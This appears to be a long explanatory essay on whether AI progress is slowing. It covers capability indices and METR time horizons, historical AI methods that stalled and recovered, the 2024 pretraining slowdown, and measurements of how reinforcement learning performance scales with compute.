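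Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. One model scores 50% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one, so the harder test is about 10 points more difficult. A second model scores 50% on the harder test but hasn't taken the easier one. It is about 10 points more capable than the first model, so it should score about 73% on the easier test. The real calculation fits hundreds of such comparisons at once and reports an uncertainty range for each model.

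The slopes explain why scores on some tests seem to jump suddenly. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4. But raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same steady improvement looks much more sudden on ARC-AGI.

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that they do, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models identically. But a single score still hides specialization, and the index misses any ability that none of its tests measures. Ho and colleagues, whose paper set out the method, found that Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. They also thought their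 collection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, and that it overstated the difficulty of the newest tests because few models had yet done well on them.

The index's units are partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Lewis argues that the gaps between scores also depend on the choice of a logistic curve, because other S-shaped formulas could fit the data as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad picture. A more serious problem is that people design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a bend in the index may come from a change in the tests.

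Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on their index corresponds to exponential growth in task length. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if capability is measured in minutes, this single update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same increase is 1.3 doublings on a logarithmic scale. No measurement establishes which scale is linear in capability.

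### Why early results hide the ceiling

If progress follows an S-curve, it would be useful to know the ceiling in advance. Early data usually cannot reveal it. Take the simplest logistic formula, score = A / (1 + M/C), with two different ceilings:

| Compute C | A = 0.6, M = 10 | A = 0.9, M = 15.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
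| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.90 |

While C is much smaller than M, the score is close to (A/M) · C. The ratio A/M is nearly the same for both curves, at 0.060 and 0.058, so a curve with a high ceiling and a distant midpoint looks like one with a lower ceiling and a nearer midpoint. At C = 2 the curves differ by 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone moves a score of 10% on a 1,000-question test by about one point. The gap becomes visible only as compute approaches the midpoint.

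Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this problem when they trained chess models by reinforcement learning. Most of their runs stopped well before the scores leveled off, so they fitted a log-linear curve instead of estimating a ceiling. That was a sensible way to describe their data, but a log-linear curve has no ceiling, so it cannot be used to predict where progress will end. Early scores, however fast they rise, do not show whether the ceiling is high or low, so optimists and pessimists who forecast one from early data are both assuming it.

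### A test, a method and a field

"Plateau" can refer to a test, a method or the whole field. When scores on a test flatten, the models may be improving as fast as ever. Ho and colleagues expected OpenAI's o1 and o3 to both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, even though o3 was clearly more capable on their scale.

Gains from one method can flatten while the field as a whole keeps progressing. Forethought noted in January 2025 that efforts to scale up pretraining had run into difficulties after GPT-4 and that much larger models had not yet appeared. Pretraining was yielding less improvement per year, partly because its inputs were growing more slowly. By then developers had turned to reinforcement learning and inference compute, and the best models kept improving.

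A field's best score can also stay flat while one method improves fast, if that method starts far behind. If the best systems stay at 80 on some scale while a new method climbs from 20 to 70, the record won't change until the new method passes 80.

Improving a method can raise the level at which its curve flattens. Other improvements make the curve steeper or shift it to the left, so that the same result takes less compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) raised the estimated ceiling of one training recipe from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. A ceiling estimated from one recipe is therefore a poor guide to the limit of reinforcement learning, let alone of AI.

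### How S-curves add up

A series of methods can produce steady growth overall even though each one slows down. Suppose each new method eventually adds 30 points, following an S-curve over time that takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of those points. If the midpoints of successive methods are three years apart, the total rises by about 10 points every year. If one method is never developed, the yearly gain falls to about 3 points at its lowest and recovers only as the next method's gains pick up.

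For this to work, people have to start on the next method while the old one still looks best. In the example, when one method is improving fastest, the next has delivered only about 5% of its eventual gain. Small trials may not identify the right successor either, since Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes that led at low compute fell behind at high compute. The new gains must also add to the old ones. Reinforcement learning's did because it starts from a pretrained model, whereas a method that starts from nothing has to catch up first. The next method also has to be affordable at the scale where it starts to matter.

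The arrival of reasoning models may be a case of one S-curve taking over from another. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models and found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the lines met in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, and the method also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

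Lewis offers another explanation, which is that the tests changed. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 on, and reasoning models were strongest in these skills. The new tests also separated models more sharply, which could have made a constant rate of progress look faster. Todd's review in October 2026 found that AI had stayed on the faster trend, so the change was probably more than a chance fluctuation. But the review does not rule out Lewis's explanation, because a lasting change in the tests could keep the trend looking faster.

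## AI methods that rose fast and then slowed

Several AI methods have followed the course that skeptics describe. Researchers made quick gains, predicted success within a few years and then made little progress, sometimes for decades. But the causes differed, progress in most of these areas resumed once researchers changed the method, and some other areas never stalled for long. The most recent slowdown was in pretraining in 2024, and the next method was already in use when the press reported it.

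### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

The translation program had only 250 dictionary entries and six rules, according to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004). A rule could pick one of two English equivalents or swap two neighboring items. For example, the stem "ugl-" became "angle" or "coal" depending on the ending that followed it. No rule used anything beyond the adjacent item, and the sixty or so test sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. The team had written many of the codes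 to fit those sentences. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the codes for a few months and then dropped them.

The agencies that funded such research later asked a committee known as ALPAC to judge the results. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the committee's 1966 National Academies report, describes a reading test using Russian physics texts. People who read raw machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When Georgetown had people correct machine output in 1962, the process took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

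ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences next to the output of four newer systems, noted that the old ones were easier to read, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that this comparison, which makes translation look worse after ten years of work, was invalid. The 1954 program handled sentences chosen in advance, while the later systems had to translate whatever they received. The later task was much harder, and nobody had measured how the 1954 program would do on it. Progress had still clearly fallen short of Dostert's forecast.

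Substantial US government funding then stopped for about twenty years, so the lack of progress after 1966 partly reflects a lack of money. But Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that several projects, including Georgetown's, had ended before the report appeared, and that others continued into the 1970s.

Machine translation recovered when researchers stopped writing rules by hand. In *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, Prószéky credits the recovery to large collections of text that became available in the 1990s, from which programs could learn how people translate. Neural networks brought another large improvement. In 2016 Google reported that human judges found about 60% fewer errors in its new neural system's translations of simple sentences than in its previous system's.

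### Perceptrons

The perceptron was an early neural network that learned from examples. Its inventor, Rosenblatt (1958), announced a machine that would soon recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". In the first public demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty tries. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recounts that the hardware version, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors, and that the New York Times headline was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

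A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold b. Its learning procedure finds suitable weights whenever they exist, but for some very simple tasks none exist. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0, so b must be at least 0. When one input is 1, the total is w₁ or w₂, so each weight must exceed b. When both inputs are 1, the total is w₁ + w₂, which is more than 2b and therefore more than b, since b is at least 0, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1.

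Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved many such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. By the usual account, which the Open University repeats, the book helped end funding for perceptrons, and wider cuts then brought on the first "AI winter" in the early 1970s.

*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, tracked the membership of the main professional group for AI, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few famous laboratories lost funding while the field grew. Membership measures interest rather than results, but its growth shows that the troubles of one method or a few institutions can easily be mistaken for those of a whole field.

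Adding a middle layer to the network removes the problem with two inputs, but in 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train such a network. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Large practical gains came later because they also required faster computers and more data. In 2012 a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, had an error rate of 15% in a contest to label photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

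Minsky and Papert's proofs about the single-layer perceptron are still correct, but some readers wrongly applied them to neural networks in general. Whether this case counts as a stall depends on whether the method is defined as the perceptron, which never recovered, or the neural network, which now dominates AI.

### Expert systems

In the 1980s companies put their hopes in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of the method, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The best-known expert system was XCON, which turned customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers into assembly plans. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of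 the ACM.

The slowdown came in the late 1980s, mainly because of upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. Expert systems were meant to replace scarce experts, but maintaining them required specialists who were also scarce, and few companies could afford to hire them. Upkeep could cause this slowdown even if XCON's accuracy had not leveled off.

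Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to avoid the narrowness of such systems by writing down everyday knowledge. Lenat estimated in the 1980s that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn everything else by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules but still cannot learn the rest by reading.

The slump that followed lasted about two decades. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares expert systems with today's language models and points out that a bust can outlast its technical cause because it reduces research funding as well as commercial investment. Deep learning, in which networks learn from data instead of rules, ended the slump. But neural network research had continued throughout, mostly under the name of machine learning, as Communications of the ACM explains, so part of the apparent twenty-year gap in AI reflects a change in what the research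 was called.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has a better measure than the older cases. The word error rate is

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it wrongly inserts, and N the number that people actually spoke. On a standard set of recorded telephone conversations called Switchboard, IBM's error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004. For several years after that, the best results hardly improved.

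The systems of that period matched short stretches of sound to statistical profiles made of overlapping bell curves. More recordings still helped, but not by much. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced these profiles with a deep neural network and kept most of the rest of the system. With the same 309 hours of training recordings, the error rate on one test dropped from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

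By October 2016 Microsoft had reached a 5.9% error rate on Switchboard, about the same as professional transcribers. Further gains on that test were small, mostly because there was little room left for improvement. This plateau looks like the one in the 2000s if you see only the scores, but the earlier one showed the limits of the method.

### Games

Reinforcement learning boomed before anyone used it to train reasoning models. In 2013 DeepMind trained a neural network on seven Atari video games, using only the screen and the score. The network beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and the next year a successor learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active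 human players of StarCraft II.

AI systems kept improving at games, but that success did not carry over to other work. OpenAI Five practiced for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, yet it could play only a limited version of Dota, with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Hardly any jobs can be simulated as fast or scored as clearly as a game. From about 2020, the leading laboratories shifted much of their effort to language models.

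Reinforcement learning became central again when developers applied it to pretrained language models, first using human ratings and then, with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, using tasks with checkable answers. The algorithms were similar to earlier ones, but a pretrained model was a much better starting point than random play. A forecaster in 2021 who judged reinforcement learning by its record outside games would not have predicted its return.

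### Dreyfus and the tree

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already generalizing from such disappointments. He found that in game playing, problem solving and translation, researchers had early successes on simple tasks, or did poor work on complex ones, and then got diminishing returns.

Much of Dreyfus's essay is a reply to Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus easily showed how far off these goals were. For example, a leading scientist had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

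Dreyfus's central argument is about what counts as progress. Two AI researchers had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Climbing does bring him closer, but the tree ends, and the skills that got him to the top are of no use for the rest of the journey. Early success is evidence of eventual success only if the remaining problems resemble the ones already solved. In translation, the remaining problems were different. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

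This objection to the inference is sound, but it does not show that any particular method will fall short of human-level AI. For that, Dreyfus needed evidence of a break between the easy problems and the hard ones. He offered the stagnation itself and an account of how people think. A chess player notices at a glance that a rook is undefended, without checking every piece, while a digital computer has to go through the possibilities one by one. Dreyfus argued that as the number of possibilities grows exponentially, this difference of degree becomes a difference in kind.

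Chess turned out to be a bad example for Dreyfus's argument. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at the game. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) has a section titled "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one titled "Nor Can Dreyfus". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by the kind of enumeration that Dreyfus had expected to fail, examining around 200 million positions a second.

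Dreyfus was more accurate about language. He argued that people learn language skills from examples, without consulting rules. The systems that later translated well also learned from examples, which supports his criticism of the rule-based methods researchers were using in 1965. But he was wrong that significant progress with language would need an entirely different sort of machine, since these systems run on digital computers.

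Deep Blue's victory fulfilled Simon's prediction about chess thirty years late, but it did not refute Dreyfus's point about the tree, because Deep Blue could only play chess. A method can fully achieve one goal without getting any closer to human-level AI. Dreyfus's argument implies that the rising scores of today's language models do not establish that the same methods will lead to human-level AI. It gives no reason to think that their progress will end soon.

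### Cases that kept improving

Machine translation, perceptrons and expert systems appear in histories of AI partly because they disappointed people so badly. A list of methods chosen for that reason will always show them rising and stalling. A fairer test would choose cases without knowing how they turned out.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study by Katja Grace, covered logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Many of these areas had improved fast, usually in small steps and at a fairly smooth rate from year to year. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to the gains as better hardware did.

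Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in ratings into an expected result. A player who is d points stronger should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. A gain of 50 points means that this year's program should score about 57% against last year's, which hardly looks like a revolution. After ten years the gap is 500 points, and the newer program should score about 95%. When Dreyfus called the chess programs stagnant, they were near the start of this climb.

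Chess also shows that a single method can keep improving for decades. For half a century, programmers used the same basic approach, a search through possible moves and replies. They refined it constantly, and computers became exponentially faster. Grace thought that hardware might account for about half of the progress. The yearly gains stayed steady while the computation behind each of them grew enormously. Without that growth, progress in chess might well have slowed too.

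Grace's cases are also biased, because a study like this needs long records, and people keep such records in areas where they expect further progress. All six areas have clear measures of success, which human-level AI lacks. The cases show that long, steady improvement is common, but they don't show how common it is among AI methods in general.

Expert systems began much like relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people doubted, both led to impressive prototypes, and startups sold both. Databases became standard in business, while the expert systems industry collapsed. Communications of the ACM, which draws this comparison, notes elsewhere that wildly optimistic predictions about computer graphics and networks eventually came true. Early excitement followed by big promises is therefore a poor sign of a coming stall, because successful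 technologies began that way too.

The pattern holds only in a weaker form. Researchers usually need more and more effort to get the same gain from a method, but a long halt does not always follow. Whether it does depends on how fast the inputs grow, how hard the remaining problems are, and whether researchers have other methods to try.

### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

Pretraining is a closer precedent for today's dispute because it is part of the current methods. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than a year passed without another improvement as large as those between the earlier GPT models.

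In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some of the company's researchers thought Orion was not reliably better at certain tasks, such as coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. These stories relied on anonymous sources describing unfinished models, but named people soon said similar things. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in December that the easy gains were over, although he saw no reason the industry could not keep scaling up.

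Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, he told the NeurIPS conference that computing power was still growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet", and that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end".

A rough calculation suggests that data was becoming a constraint in 2024 but had not yet run out. When developers spend a growing compute budget efficiently, the amount of training text should rise with about the square root of the compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. DeepSeek trained its base model on about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, or 20 times as much, which would support about 400 times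 the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the text would last a little over four years. The true stock could be a third of the estimate or three times as large, and much of the remaining text may be worse than what developers already use.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It answered more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o and solved 37% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9% for GPT-4o in the same tests. But o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, solved 87%. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token. Within two months OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers.

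Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from unfairly comparing its improvement with GPT-4's. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who tried the model early, said that a half-step in the version number meant about ten times the pretraining compute. Earlier full steps had taken about 70 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is 54% of a 70-fold one, so GPT-4.5 should have improved on its predecessor roughly half as much as GPT-4 did. It may have performed close to what the scaling laws predicted and still have been a bad investment, because reinforcement learning offered far more for the money on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

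In March 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it had become "obvious to everyone" about a year earlier that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued, as Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. Pichai still disagreed in December 2024, so it was not obvious to everyone. Russell's claim is better supported for pretraining itself, which was no longer producing large gains at the old pace. But Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities started to rise faster around the spring of 2024, when Russell said the plateau had become obvious.

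### What happened next

OpenAI had released o1 two months before the reports about Orion. In December 2024, it announced that a successor, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from 2% for the best earlier models. Some researchers doubted that the new approach, giving models more time to think, would make up for the slowdown. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton said it was "unlikely to be a silver bullet", as Landymore reported.

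The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, a gain of about 19 points a year over GPT-5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Had the best score risen from 150 at the older rate, it would have reached 160 by then, and at the newer rate it would have reached between 167 and 168. A single record can exaggerate a trend, but these figures don't look like a plateau.

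METR's time horizons also suggest that progress has not slowed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about five minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have given 2 hours and 40 minutes by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 12 hours. That figure is uncertain because METR has few tasks that long, but it would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall on the old trend.

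The time horizon at an 80% success rate also grew faster than most forecasts. Todd had predicted that it would reach six hours by the end of 2026, twice what most forecasters on the same panel expected, and in October judged that prediction to be on track.

The index and the time horizons measure finished models, after every stage of training, so they don't isolate how much of the gain came from pretraining. People who do pretraining say it has kept contributing. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and saw "no walls in sight", though Google had an interest in saying so. Todd also counts pretraining among the sources of progress that have kept working, along with reinforcement learning, inference compute and software that lets models act as agents.

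Sutskever has not changed his mind about whether current methods lead to human-level AI. In a November 2025 interview, he said current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out". He did not say how far they would go, so a year of faster progress does not refute him. The progress is evidence against reading the 2024 reports as a sign that AI as a whole had stalled.

### How long the next method took

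The stalls differ most in how long it took for a better method to appear. The dates below are approximate because methods slow down and replace one another gradually.

| Method | Slowed | What brought new gains | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based translation | By 1966 | Learning from translated text, early 1990s | About 25 years |
| Perceptrons | By 1969 | Backpropagation, 1986 | 17 years |
| Expert systems | Late 1980s | Deep learning, 2012 | About 25 years |
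| Older speech recognition | About 2004 | Deep neural networks, 2011 | About 7 years |
| Reinforcement learning in games | About 2019 | Reinforcement learning on language models, 2022 to 2024 | 3 to 5 years |
| Pretraining | 2024 | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, 2024 | Less than a year |

The waits between methods have become much shorter, plausibly for two reasons. Far more people and money now go into AI, so researchers test more alternatives at once. Recent replacements have also kept much of what came before, so researchers did not have to start over. Statistical translation made little use of the Georgetown rules, but Microsoft changed one component of a speech recognizer, and reasoning models start from a pretrained network.

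But six cases are too few to establish a trend, and progress resumed in all of them. A method that stalled for good, with nothing to replace it, would be hard to include in such a table. The short wait in 2024 was also partly luck, because OpenAI had been working on reasoning models before it needed them.

The record supports a fairly confident forecast that gains from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will also become harder to get. It is a much weaker basis for forecasting the field as a whole. AI kept improving after pretraining slowed because another method, reinforcement learning, was ready, and people now happen to count it among current methods. If reinforcement learning also slows and continual learning takes over, AI might still reach human level on schedule, but those who doubted that current methods would be enough would have been right.

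## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also has diminishing returns, which several research groups have measured since late 2025. When a team trains one model on one set of problems by one method, the model's scores eventually level off. A better method, a larger model or more pretraining can raise that level. Experts disagree about how much the leading companies can still gain by spending more, and those companies publish very little about their training runs.

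### What researchers measure

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers. A model may write from a few to hundreds of answers per question, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. When Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, 64 of their 80 GPUs (the chips that do the computation) generated answers and the other 16 updated the model.

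Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and performance by the pass rate, which is the average share of attempts with a correct final answer. They kept 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems out of training and had the model try each of the 1,000 problems 16 times every 100 training steps. The pass rate therefore measures how well the model solves new problems of the kind it is practicing, but not how well it does other kinds of work.

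Other researchers count training steps or arithmetic operations. These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate, because a step takes more operations once the model writes longer answers, and a GPU does fewer useful operations per hour when the model is generating answers than when it is training on them.

### Ceiling, steepness and midpoint

Khatri and colleagues fitted their pass rates with an S-curve:

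R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, M the midpoint, at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B the steepness. With a B of 1, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute, and with a B of 2 it takes only 9 times as much. The team's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. It reaches 45.5% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54.8% after 4,000, 59.2% after 8,000 and 60.5% after 16,000. The last doubling uses as many GPU-hours as all the training before it and adds 1.3 points.

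The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how changes to the training recipe affect the curve.

| Design choice | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Rule for turning scores into updates (the loss function) | Two newer rules gave a much higher ceiling than a common older one |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Higher ceiling |
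| Dropping problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| More problems per update | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing new attempts without waiting for each update to finish | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| Different ways of rescaling the scores | Little difference |

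These effects depend on the rest of the recipe, so a recipe's ceiling cannot be predicted by adding them up. When the team reversed one ScaleRL choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling hardly moved, and most reversals only made training less efficient. The extra precision, which had raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe, made little difference to the same model once the other improvements were in place, but it still helped a larger model.

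In the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate leveled off near 65%. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL had suggested an error margin of about 2 points for such estimates. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same data, did much worse. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, which changed to 74% when some of the early data was left out.

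This is a good result for a modest extrapolation. The team used the early part of a run to predict the later part, over a doubling of compute, when the curve was already close to its ceiling. On a larger model, the team extrapolated over an almost threefold increase, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Companies have increased compute by larger factors, such as the tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Predictability also depended on the training recipe, since the team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The whole 100,000 GPU-hour run would occupy a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the size xAI used for Grok 4, for half an hour, although GPUs differ in speed.

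In the largest run, scores on the 2024 AIME rose along with the pass rate, so the gains extended beyond the set of problems the team had drawn from. But in runs with few problems per update, scores on outside tests stagnated while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

### Runs that stop before the plateau

Many teams cannot afford to train until scores level off, so they fit a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of compute. Large companies have published such lines too. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the pass rate on training problems rises log-linearly with the number of training steps, and accuracy on unseen tasks rises smoothly. Meta did not publish how much compute the steps used.

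In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the same training runs to see which predicts better. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a separate run added 5,000 coding problems. They used only the first 200 steps for the fits, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the S-curve and the straight line were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off and fell further and further below it. Two runs are too few to show that the coding problems caused the difference, but the mixed run shows that a straight-line forecast can fail before compute doubles.

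Predictions also depended on what the team tested. They held up well on mathematics tests and were less reliable on coding and planning.

Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation for both shapes, using a mathematical model in which a network first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training shifts probability toward strategies that have worked. Progress is slow when working strategies are rare, because the network seldom has a success to learn from, and slow again when they are common, because few failures remain to correct. It is fastest in between, which produces an S-curve. They prove that both formulas approximate this process over a limited range, with errors below 1% while the chance of choosing a working strategy rises by up to 30 percentage points. A close fit over such a range is not evidence that either formula holds beyond it.

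The slope of a straight line also combines two things that a forecaster would want to know separately. Around the midpoint of an S-curve, each doubling of compute adds roughly

0.17 × (A − R₀) × B

to the pass rate. A recipe that can gain 31 points in total, with a B of 2, and one that can gain 62 points, with a B of 1, both rise by about 10 points per doubling there. Someone who measures only the slope cannot tell which of them is about to run out.

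### What pretraining contributes

A reasoning model's gains from reinforcement learning depend on the model it starts from. To measure this, Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which would have cost far too much with large language models, so they used chess. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then taught them to write out possible lines of play before moving, and finally applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. The results of 36 combinations fit the formula

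R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the points gained for every tenfold increase in compute.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. As compute increased, the models' ranking by loss came to predict their ranking by score almost perfectly, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest level. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the number of tokens. The team found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, starting reinforcement learning from 14 points between 10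 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Starting reinforcement learning from a weakly pretrained model gave poor results.

These models are more than a thousand times smaller than the leading ones, so the exact shares may not hold for larger models. The direction of the result matters more for the dispute about current methods. If it holds at scale, reinforcement learning can't simply replace pretraining as the source of progress when pretraining slows, because the same amount of reinforcement learning adds less to a weaker pretrained model.

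### Ord's argument that the cheap gains are ending

The best-known case for a coming slowdown comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows AIME scores rising from about 20% to 80% with roughly 100 times more inference compute. The other shows them rising from about 33% to 66% with roughly 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. Because the second line is about half as steep, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this reckoning, matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

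A later OpenAI chart supports the estimate. From the earliest version of o1 to the final o3, reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold and the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. The estimate of 10,000 is rounded up, though. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the compute at the rate in the o1 chart, and about 7,400 times at the rate in the later chart.

Ord also compared how many tokens different models needed for the same score. o3 was trained with ten times o1's reinforcement learning compute and needed about a third as many tokens, which fits the rule. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, but Ord had no figure for its training compute and assumed another tenfold increase, so this comparison doesn't independently test the rule.

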